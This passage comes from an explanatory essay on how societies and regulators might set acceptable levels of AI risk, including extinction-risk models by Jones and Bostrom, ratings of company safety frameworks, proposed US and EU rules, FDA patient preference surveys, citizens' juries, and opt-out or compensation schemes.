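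The pair then behaves like a single buyer with a risk tolerance of $4 million. In 1968, Robert Wilson showed that the risk tolerances of an investment syndicate's members add in this way if their caution varies with wealth according to formulas of the same shape. *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1989) proves that for risk-averse members who agree on the probabilities, this is the only case in which the group's choices never depend on how it divides the money.

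Other groups may refuse each of two gambles but accept a lottery that decides which of the two they get. This can happen because each gamble suits different members, and the lottery gives everyone a chance of getting the one that suits them. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this a "Horror". So even when people can share money freely, they can't always combine their risk attitudes into a single consistent one.

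For AI systems, this helps with repair bills, legal costs and lost income, which hospitals and insurers can divide by contract. It does much less for patients and pedestrians. Bob can't give Ann some of his healthy years when the first strain spreads, and the 18 people injured in a bad year can't transfer part of their injuries to those who weren't hurt. A compensation fund can share the financial loss, but the regulator still has to decide how much risk of death and injury each person must bear.

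## What changes when the harm could be catastrophic?

Compensation only works if both a payer and a recipient are left after the harm. Some AI developers and governments worry about much larger harms that would make everyone a bystander, such as a pandemic that someone engineers with an AI model's help, or AI systems that escape human control.

Nobody can opt out of a catastrophic risk such as a pandemic, whereas a patient who distrusts a diagnostic AI can sometimes ask for a doctor. Refusing to buy or even build a dangerous model does little good if another company releases one.

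Nobody could pay the damages for a large enough catastrophe. At about $10 million for each death, a typical US figure, a company with $1 trillion could pay for at most 100,000 deaths. It would lose the same $1 trillion if everyone on Earth died, so liability gives it no extra reason to avoid the larger disaster.

The argument that a long series of choices should make almost everyone risk-neutral also fails when the harm could be catastrophic. Even a cautious chooser preferred the uneven system when the choice covered more than about 230 independent years. But if each year brings a 1% chance of extinction, humanity has only a 10% chance of lasting 230 years, and good years can't make up for extinction.

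### How much extinction risk is prosperity worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) presents a simple model of this choice, in which a society decides how long to use an advanced AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1%, and chose 10% to be generous to AI, since US growth has averaged about 2%.

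To compare the gain with the risk, Jones needs a value for a year of life. If preventing the death of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, about six times what an average American consumes in a year. Another year of AI then costs 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption and brings a gain of 10%, so society should go ahead. As people get richer, however, life becomes more valuable relative to further growth. They should stop when

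value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = g/δ = 10%/1% = 10

where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk of extinction.

How soon they reach that point depends on γ, a parameter economists call relative risk aversion. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much.

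| γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the risk from the first year of AI is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, while the gain is still only 10%. Society should then never start using AI, for any of these values of γ.

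In a second version, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts the AI. The next table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. "Longer lives" means that AI also halves the yearly death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
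| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would make a year of life only one-sixth better than an average American's year today, and ordinary growth would bring half of that benefit anyway. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. They are the same kind of good that extinction would take away, so a society that cares little about getting richer may still accept a large risk to live longer.

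Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, and γ is 2, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of value. If lives also get longer, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. That figure is partly due to a fixed birth rate, which makes the population grow faster when people live longer. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones gets 50%.

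### Is Jones's parameter a risk attitude?

γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which is only one possible reason for caution. Jones's society follows expected utility theory and gives extinction no more weight than its probability. If it also had the risk function r(p) = p², the acceptable risk would fall by about half. For γ = 2 and 10% growth, it would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%, or from 29% to 16% with longer lives.

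People who are equally risk-averse (the same γ) can still disagree about whether to speed up or stop AI progress, because they have different amounts to lose. With γ at 2, Jones's formula implies that someone with average US consumption should accept AI if its yearly extinction risk is below 1.7%. Someone with half that consumption should accept a risk of up to 4%, and someone with twice as much only 0.8%.

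Jones acknowledges that the model also omits any extra harm from extinction. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, because extinction would leave no survivors and no future generations. Someone who thinks so should accept less risk than the table suggests, even if they are risk-neutral.

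The model also leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* adds pauses to it, and corrected code from 2025 shows that pausing is sometimes the best choice.

### Would an older person want AI sooner?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument about longer lives much further. He compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure ageing. His calculations count only the interests of people alive now.

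In the simplest one, people have 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years instead, the limit would be 33%.

With 1,400 years at stake, even strong caution makes a limited difference. A chooser with r(p) = p² would still accept a risk of up to 83%. Bostrom represents caution differently, by making each extra year of life worth a little less than the one before. His risk-aversion parameter of 0.26, which comes from health economics, lowers the limit in this simple choice only to about 93%.

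That parameter probably understates how cautious people are about gambles with their whole lives. Under the standard formula, it implies that someone would accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a 60% chance of doubling the rest of their life. Bostrom himself notes that few people would take this gamble at even odds, and many would surely refuse it at 40% too.

Most of the paper is about when to launch, since waiting allows researchers to make AI safer but leaves people exposed to ordinary causes of death. Suppose a launch now has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and this falls by a tenth of its current value each year. One person is healthy and has a 1% chance of dying each year, while another is frail and has a 10% chance. (We invented these numbers and held each person's yearly chance of dying constant.)

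| Chance of living to see a successful launch | Launch now | Launch in 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy person | 80% | 84% |
| Frail person | 80% | 39% |

Waiting eight years is best for the healthy person but halves the frail person's chance. If each cares only about living to see a successful launch, their disagreement doesn't depend on their risk attitudes. Bostrom adds that people with a poor quality of life also have reason to want an earlier launch, and that giving priority to the worst off makes the best launch date earlier. Greater risk aversion makes it later, though in his models the risk remaining at launch falls only somewhat.

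For many of the settings Bostrom tries, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it. Researchers could use the pause to test the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Critics of the surgery analogy

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of argument for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic, in a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem and so has hardly any relevance for policy, but expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the perspective as a complete view, but that it could be part of a better one.

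That reply is fair, but it makes the 97% figure a poor guide to what society should accept. A patient who chooses surgery risks one life, and their children can outlive a failed operation. Many living people care whether their children survive and whether humanity has a future, which a count of their own remaining years leaves out. Bostrom also cites his earlier work, which found that very long delays can be best if future generations count and waiting makes extinction less likely.

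The surgery analogy also assumes a patient who can consent, but a few people would decide on deployment for everyone. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. An executive who hopes to live for centuries may therefore represent the public poorly, even though an accident would kill the executive too.

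### What do AI companies consider unacceptable?

The leading developers currently set most of their own limits, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. These describe which dangerous abilities a company will test for, which safeguards it will use and when it might stop. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

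| Company | Overall score | Score for defining a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | below 10% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | below 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | below 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | below 10% |
| Magic | 11% | below 10% |
| Naver | 10% | below 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | below 10% |

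Some companies specify how bad a harm must be. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but doesn't specify a tolerance for losing control of an AI. Meta lists catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

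None of them specifies what probability of such a harm it would accept. Two companies could therefore share OpenAI's definition of severe harm even if one would accept a one in a hundred chance of it and the other only one in a million.

No company described how it had chosen its risk tolerance. Nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance, including the public's views. Google DeepMind scored 10%, for drawing on research and information from industry forums.

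Anthropic and OpenAI also allowed themselves to judge their safeguards against their competitors'. Anthropic's framework let it lower its safeguards if a rival had developed equally dangerous AI without those safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If every company reasons this way, the most reckless one can end up determining how much risk they all accept.

The researchers wanted companies to express their tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. That would be much clearer, but it's risk-neutral. Under a limit of one expected death a year, one certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths would be equally acceptable. A company that wanted to be more cautious about larger disasters would need a separate, stricter limit for each size of disaster.

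These scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, and a company might be more careful than its framework requires or might break its promises. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is for a 2025 framework that it replaced in February 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has since told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Auditors can check whether a company keeps to its limits, but that doesn't make the limits acceptable to everyone else.

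### Does the developer or the government judge?

European and Californian rules make these frameworks legally important but still leave much of the judgement to developers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. The Code requires them to set and justify risk acceptance criteria and to send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge their reasons.

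California's law, SB 53, makes large developers publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it. The law defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, but doesn't set an acceptable probability. Stelling and colleagues note that it's legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a company that makes vague promises has fewer specific commitments to break. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California applies the law to matter well beyond the state. Published frameworks are becoming the common approach in the US and abroad, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

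In September 2026 a group of campaign organisations asked the Senate to change this. Their letter, which ARI (2026) published, called for the government, rather than AI companies, to set binding safety standards, and for mandatory independent audits. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would move at least some of the judgement to the government, but none is law yet.

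| Rule or proposal | Who decides what is acceptable | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, with review by the AI Office | The European Commission can tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | No approval before release, but fines afterwards |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | No binding federal standards, so largely the developer until the government intervenes | The government can block dangerous models |
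| MONITOR Act | Government, with evidence from independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government, which sets standards and tests models itself | The Commerce Secretary can block release |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. The government could also limit how fast a developer's AI gains new abilities. The power to issue emergency stop orders would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin.

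A Republican and a Democratic representative introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the original version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two proposals. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Under these proposals, a cautious state can demand more, but it can't protect its residents from a catastrophe that starts with a model in another state or country.

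Giving the decision to the government would stop companies from judging their own products, but it wouldn't by itself settle how cautious to be. An official deciding whether a model is "unacceptably dangerous" would still have to choose how high a chance of catastrophe to accept and what benefits could justify it. In Jones's model with γ at 2, the highest acceptable chance is 4.9% if AI brings only faster growth and 29% if it also doubles how long people live. An official could reach either figure without saying which benefits they had counted.

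### Can surveys find an acceptable chance of catastrophe?

An official could ask the public, but common poll questions don't measure what chance of catastrophe people would accept. For instance, the AI newsletter Transformer reported in December 2026 that US voters want the next president to support slowing AI down. That preference, like general worry about AI, reveals little about risk attitudes, because a voter who wants a slowdown could accept a 1% chance of catastrophe or none.

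A better survey would state the benefits as well as the risk. Otherwise, when asked what chance of extinction is acceptable, one person may imagine a cure for cancer and another a better chatbot, and their answers won't be comparable. The survey would also need to test different wordings, since a 1% chance that everyone dies may sound much less serious than 80 million expected deaths, though the expected number of deaths is the same.

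Even then, people may not have thought through their answers, as the surveys about bowel scans and road deaths showed. Extinction is much harder to imagine than either, and nobody has experience deciding whether to risk it.

Real choices are better evidence in some ways, but they involve much smaller risks. The $10 million value of preventing a death in Jones's model means someone would accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death for about $1,000. The same person might refuse a one-in-ten risk for $1 million, and might refuse to expose their whole family to that risk at any price.

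Someone who answers that no chance of catastrophe is acceptable should also be asked about catastrophes the AI could help prevent. Suppose other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, have a 2% chance of ending humanity this century. If an AI system would halve that chance but add a 0.5% risk of its own, the total would fall to about 1.5%. A person who would still refuse the AI may think that causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one, or may not have considered the other dangers.

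## How can a risk attitude be set legitimately?

An official who approves an AI model accepts some chance of harm on behalf of people who took no part in the decision. A hospital that sets an alarm threshold does the same on a smaller scale. Some of those people would have been more cautious and others bolder, and every method of combining their attitudes faces serious objections. So it matters how the decision-maker chooses a risk attitude, as well as which one they choose. A decision is legitimate if even people who dislike it have good reason to accept how it was made.

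### Five tests

*Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) turns the OECD's guidelines on public deliberation into a checklist of 77 items. Much of it concerns whether the people affected have a voice, whether participants give reasons that others can examine, whether they know enough to judge, and whether decision-makers have to respond. For risky technology, we can add whether a decision can be revised when the evidence or people's views change.

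Public reasons matter because people can dispute them. A hospital might say it chose the steady system because its emergency department couldn't treat 18 people at once. Patients can check that reason, unlike a statement that the hospital judged the risk acceptable.

A risk attitude should be revised carefully when the harm is rare. The uneven system will probably have no bad year in its first three, so a good early record is hardly a reason to accept more risk.

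The tests can also conflict. A committee of engineers may be highly competent but give pedestrians no voice, a common complaint about standards bodies. Frost and colleagues had to balance the help of policy experts, who know what a government can use, against the danger that they would steer the discussion.

### How the FDA asked patients about risk

For more than a decade, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used surveys of how much risk patients accept. In the best-known example, a study of weight-loss devices published in January 2015, researchers surveyed 540 American adults with obesity. Participants chose between imaginary devices that differed in features such as the amount of weight lost, how long the loss lasted, the type of surgery and the chance of dying. The Australian breast-screening survey described earlier used the same method, called a discrete-choice experiment.

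The researchers estimated how much each feature mattered to respondents and grouped them by the risk they would accept. They then built a tool that calculates the smallest weight loss for which patients would accept a given risk, or the largest risk of death they would accept for a given weight loss. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01% chance of dying in return for a loss of about 10% of their body weight that lasts five years.

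Small changes in wording can affect such answers. The FDA's *Patient Preference Information* (2016) cites an experiment in which more people chose surgery when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. The agency therefore recommends stating chances both ways, using numbers instead of words like "low", and giving people a tutorial and a quiz if they complete a survey alone. For the obesity study, researchers interviewed patients face to face while designing the questions and tested the answers for consistency.

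### A device that missed its target

That month the FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant that blocks signals in the nerve between the brain and the stomach. According to Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, which reproduces the agency's summary of the evidence, patients with a working implant lost 24.4% of their excess weight in a year, while patients with a sham implant lost 15.9%. The difference fell short of the trial's goal of at least 10 percentage points. The trial also missed its other main weight-loss goal but met its safety goal.

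Drug Discovery and Development reports that the FDA considered the trial, an expert panel's favourable advice, and the survey, which showed that some patients would accept the implant's risks for the weight loss they could expect. Gebben confirms in *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information over the Total Product Life Cycle* that the survey was part of the agency's assessment of benefits and risks. But RTI, the research institute that worked on the survey, acknowledges in *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* that nobody can say how much weight the agency gave it.

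A rough comparison suggests that the survey supported approval only weakly. For a patient of average size in the trial, losing 24.4% of excess weight means losing about 9.5% of body weight, close to the 10% in the example. But the sham group lost about 6%, so the implant added only about 3%. The trial's weight data also covered 18 months, not five years. Nobody in the trial died, but only 157 patients had a working implant, and it would take about 30,000 without a death to be 95% confident that the risk of death is below 0.01%. A survey can show what risks patients would accept, but the FDA still needs other evidence that a device's risks are that low.

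The survey didn't isolate risk attitudes either. A patient might refuse the implant because they give extra importance to a small chance of death, or because losing weight matters little to them. The FDA didn't need to separate these reasons, since it only had to know whether enough well-informed patients would want the implant. So a hospital couldn't take a risk function from this survey and apply it to an AI system's one-in-ten chance of a bad year.

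The FDA could also avoid choosing one attitude for everyone. In a blog post quoted by JD Supra, the agency said it may approve a device for a particular group if well-informed patients in that group would think its benefits outweigh its risks. Cautious patients can decline the implant. FDA's *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making* describes a similar case, home dialysis, which has rare but serious complications and used to require a partner to be present. A manufacturer's survey found that some patients would accept the risk of doing it alone, and this informed the FDA's decision to broaden the machine's approved uses.

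### Could the FDA do the same for AI?

None of the FDA's examples there is an AI device, and the areas it lists for its own studies, such as diabetes, heart failure and chronic pain, don't include AI. The lists aren't exhaustive, so the agency may have considered patients' preferences about an AI device.

Diagnostic AI would be a sensible candidate for patient preference studies. According to FDA's *Patient Preference-Sensitive Areas*, these studies are useful, for example, when patients and professionals may value benefits and risks differently. In the bowel-scan study described earlier, patients accepted over three times as many false alarms as professionals did. European regulators have less experience with the method. In interviews for *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies*, they said they seldom received such studies and didn't consider them systematically.

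Of the five tests, preference studies do well on competence, at least when researchers check that respondents understand the numbers. They also help with public reasons. *The value of quantitative patient preferences in regulatory benefit-risk assessment* points out that such studies let a regulator compare patients' tolerance of risk with its own. If the FDA relies on a study, it generally describes the study in its public summary of the decision.

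A weakness of patient preference surveys is that companies choose whether to submit them. The FDA replaced its 2016 guidance in March 2026, but submission is still voluntary, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on patient preference information for devices*. A manufacturer has little reason to submit a survey in which patients turned its device down. Patients are also the wrong people to ask, or at least not the only ones, when a system can hurt bystanders. If one AI reads every scan in a hospital, a cautious patient can't decline it as they could an implant.

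### Two British juries choose an AI

A citizens' jury brings together a small cross-section of the public to hear experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries held in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each had 18 members, who received £500 for five days. Jurors had to decide whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the systems less accurate.

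The 36 jurors considered three systems in four settings. The first system explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, the second was as accurate as the expert and explained its decisions in part, and the third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. The table shows how many jurors chose each system.

| Setting | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
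|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The medical results are nearly the reverse of those in the 43-country survey of hospital patients, where about 70% preferred a highly accurate AI they could understand to an even more accurate one they couldn't. The five days of evidence the jurors heard may explain the difference. Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 jurors were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improved. But that was a different question, and the jurors didn't vote on the three systems beforehand, so we can't tell how many changed their minds.

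The choice of witnesses may also have mattered. In the medical settings, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two settings, they heard from people who would use the systems. Nobody who might lose a job or their liberty because of the AI gave evidence.

The juries informed official British guidance on explaining AI decisions, but van der Veer and colleagues don't report that any organisation changed a system or a threshold as a result.

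### Australia's jury on AI in health care

Frost and colleagues used their checklist to assess a larger exercise, a national jury they ran in 2023 on when, if ever, Australia's health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The organisers invited 6,000 randomly selected households and chose a group of volunteers that matched the population in age, gender, ancestry, education and location. The 28 who completed the process spent 15 days learning online and three days together in Sydney. Each received A$1,015, plus travel and meals.

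The share of jurors who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%, and support for AI increased. The jury met 67 of the 77 items on the checklist, though three of its four assessors had helped run it. Nearly a third of the jurors wanted more time, and three felt not everyone had an equal chance to speak. The organisers also hadn't told jurors who had chosen the evidence.

The jury's main weakness was a lack of accountability. Few policymakers took part, and those responsible for the relevant policies hadn't committed to responding, so a health minister could ignore the recommendations without explaining why. A hospital or regulator that wants a jury's help should therefore promise beforehand to adopt its advice or publish reasons for rejecting it.

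A jury of 28 is also too small to measure public opinion precisely. If the public were evenly divided between the steady and uneven systems, a random jury of that size would split 18 to 10 or wider about 18% of the time. It would also have a 43% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 3% of the population. That's a serious problem if, say, wheelchair users face most of the danger from a taxi fleet. Organisers can reserve places for such a group, but a majority vote can still overrule its members.

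### Does discussion change people's tolerance of risk?

The Australian jurors' growing support for AI doesn't show that they became less risk-averse. They may have learned that AI makes fewer mistakes than they feared, or that doctors make more than they thought.

Deliberative polls are better suited to detecting a change. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains, organisers survey a random sample, give participants balanced information, let them question competing experts and discuss the issue in small groups, then survey them again. Average opinions often change substantially. Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll on chatbots in 2023, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US, but its questions were about how chatbots should behave and didn't measure attitudes to risk.

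Discussion can also bring people's views closer together. In an experiment on policy questions, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found that the gap between the most extreme opinions in each group narrowed after the group talked, whether or not participants had prepared with an AI, though the effect was strongest among those who had. If the same happened with risk attitudes, a regulator would find them easier to combine. But people can converge because they heard good arguments or because the quieter ones gave in, and the regulator couldn't tell which from a vote taken afterwards.

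No published jury or poll on AI appears to have tested whether its participants' risk attitudes changed. Organisers could easily do this by asking people, before and after the discussion, to choose between the steady system and versions of the uneven one with increasingly severe bad years. A risk-neutral person would switch to the steady system once the bad year exceeded 20 harms, while someone with the risk function r(p) = p² would switch at about 10.5. If people accepted the stated probabilities both times, a change in their switching point would show that they had become more or less cautious or had changed their minds about how bad it is for harms to happen together. A few follow-up questions could distinguish between these two explanations.

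### When developers ask the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the principles it used for Claude 3. So the public influenced a model that people used, but Anthropic decided which suggestion to adopt.

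Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, note that this exercise included only US citizens. Their own study covered what 1,500 people in 75 countries wanted from AI. Truthfulness was requested by 49% of them, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. Some wanted guardrails and others rejected them.

A broad request, such as one for truthfulness, doesn't set a risk attitude. Two people who both make that request may disagree about whether a model should answer at 60% confidence. A developer would have to ask people how many wrong answers they would accept for each extra right one, then publish the threshold it chose so that outsiders could check whether people's responses had affected it.

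### Rules with public comment

A regulator can publish a draft rule, invite comments and issue a final version with its reasons. Defenders of this approach point out that anyone, including bystanders, may comment, and that in the US a court can overturn a rule if the agency ignored important objections. The regulator is accountable in a way that a jury isn't, and can amend the rule later.

In practice, companies can pay specialists to follow every draft, but few pedestrians will hear about any of them. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares public consultations on AI in the US, Colombia and Australia. According to its subtitle, policymakers "are not really listening" to citizens' concerns. Governments tend to rely on AI experts, many of whom work for major AI suppliers or have ties to them.

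Still, regulators don't always do what industry asks. The FDA consulted in much the same way on its new guidance on patient preferences, though the guidance isn't a binding rule. RAPS reports that Pfizer and AdvaMed, which represents device makers, both wanted the title to specify medical devices, but the published title, *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026), doesn't. That was a minor request. Gebben, an economist at the FDA, says the agency adopted many of the suggestions it received, although RAPS found only minor changes from the draft of 18 months earlier.

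Consultation can also change how an algorithm works. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a medical algorithm that its designers replaced after several rounds of consultation with the people it affected. The new one weighs ten variables, and both doctors and patient groups praised it. This shows that ordinary people can contribute to a technical decision, but repeated consultation takes time. A regulator that needs to respond to a new AI model within weeks may have to set a temporary rule first and consult afterwards.

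### Consent and opting out

The most direct way to respect people's risk attitudes is to let them decide for themselves. If a hospital explains what its AI does and lets each patient choose a specialist instead, it doesn't have to measure or average anyone's attitude, and no majority overrules a cautious patient.

Asking every patient takes time, so a hospital may prefer to use the AI unless a patient opts out. *Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy* reports that a British jury, which included people with cancer and carers, chose an "informed opt-out" in 2022 for a study using patients' anonymised data. Letting an AI diagnose someone is a bigger step than using their data. Many patients also keep the default, so a low opt-out rate may only mean that they didn't read the letter offering the choice.

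An opt-out also requires an alternative, which may be expensive, so the choice is harder to protect when fewer people make it. Suppose a screening service for 50,000 women must spend $1 million a year to keep a small team of specialists who can work without AI. In the breast-screening survey, 42% of respondents were strongly averse to AI taking over. If the same share of the women opt out, the team costs about $48 for each of them. If only 1% do, it costs $2,000 each, and the service will be under pressure to close the team.

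Bystanders can't opt out, and giving each of them a right to refuse would let any one of them veto the system.

### Paying the people at risk

A company could instead pay people for the risk before anyone gets hurt. The argument is that those who benefit from a system should share the benefit with those it endangers, which could make imposing the risk closer to a fair exchange. If the company can't afford the payments, that suggests the benefits aren't worth the risk.

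For example, suppose robotaxis give 200,000 people who never use them an extra 1-in-20,000 chance of serious injury each year, or 10 more injuries a year. If a risk-neutral person would accept that risk for $50 a year, the company would have to pay $10 million a year. With 50 million rides a year, that adds 20 cents to each fare.

A cautious resident with r(p) = p² weights such a small chance at almost twice its probability and would want about $100. Paying everyone $50 would undercompensate that resident. Raising the payment to $100 would double the cost and still not satisfy people who would refuse at any price. The company also can't set payments by asking residents to name a price, because even the bold ones would have a reason to exaggerate their caution.

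People who badly need money may accept $10 for the same risk, which gives the company a reason to test its cars in poor neighbourhoods. A regulator can prevent this by setting one price for the whole city. It should also make the total payment rise with the number of injuries, since a fixed fee gives the company no reason to make its cars safer.

Even if people are paid before an accident, victims still need compensation afterwards. The US has long run a fund that compensates people injured by certain vaccines without making them prove fault. A tax on each dose pays for it. A similar fund for AI could pay victims quickly and keep paying if one company went bankrupt. But it would need large reserves if many systems could fail in the same year.

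### Public limits, private choices

These approaches can work together if the public sets limits on harm to others and users choose within them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a version of this for language models, "personalisation within bounds", in which people can adjust a model as they like as long as it respects certain community rules. For self-driving cars, a regulator could limit speed and the risk to pedestrians, and let passengers choose how gently the car drives.

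This scheme has the advantage of giving each decision to the people who bear its consequences. A cautious passenger can choose a slower ride without imposing one on everybody, but nobody can get a faster ride by making cyclists less safe. Users can also change their settings when their preferences change, without waiting for a new rule.

It is hard to decide which choices affect only the user. A hospital could let each patient choose an alarm threshold for polyps between 4% and 14%, the thresholds of the typical patient and the typical professional in the bowel-scan study, since the patient undergoes any unnecessary colonoscopy. But a lower threshold means more colonoscopies, and if the hospital can perform only a limited number, a patient who chooses a low threshold makes someone else wait. The hospital could narrow the range when waiting lists grow, as long as it publishes the rule and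 lets patients challenge it.

Limits on individual users can also fail to prevent the worst outcomes. Even if every passenger chose a permitted setting, a faulty update could make thousands of cars fail on the same day. The regulator would therefore also need a limit for the whole fleet, including how much harm it may cause in a bad year.

Somebody still has to set that limit, and pedestrians will disagree about it. A jury that includes the people in most danger could recommend how much weight a bad year should get, and a larger poll could show whether the public agrees. An elected government, or a regulator answerable to it, could then set the limit, publish its reasons and review it on a fixed date. Residents who wanted a stricter limit would still lose, but they would know the reasons and when they could argue for it again. This would be slow and expensive, so it makes more sense for a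 city's taxi fleet than for an office chatbot.
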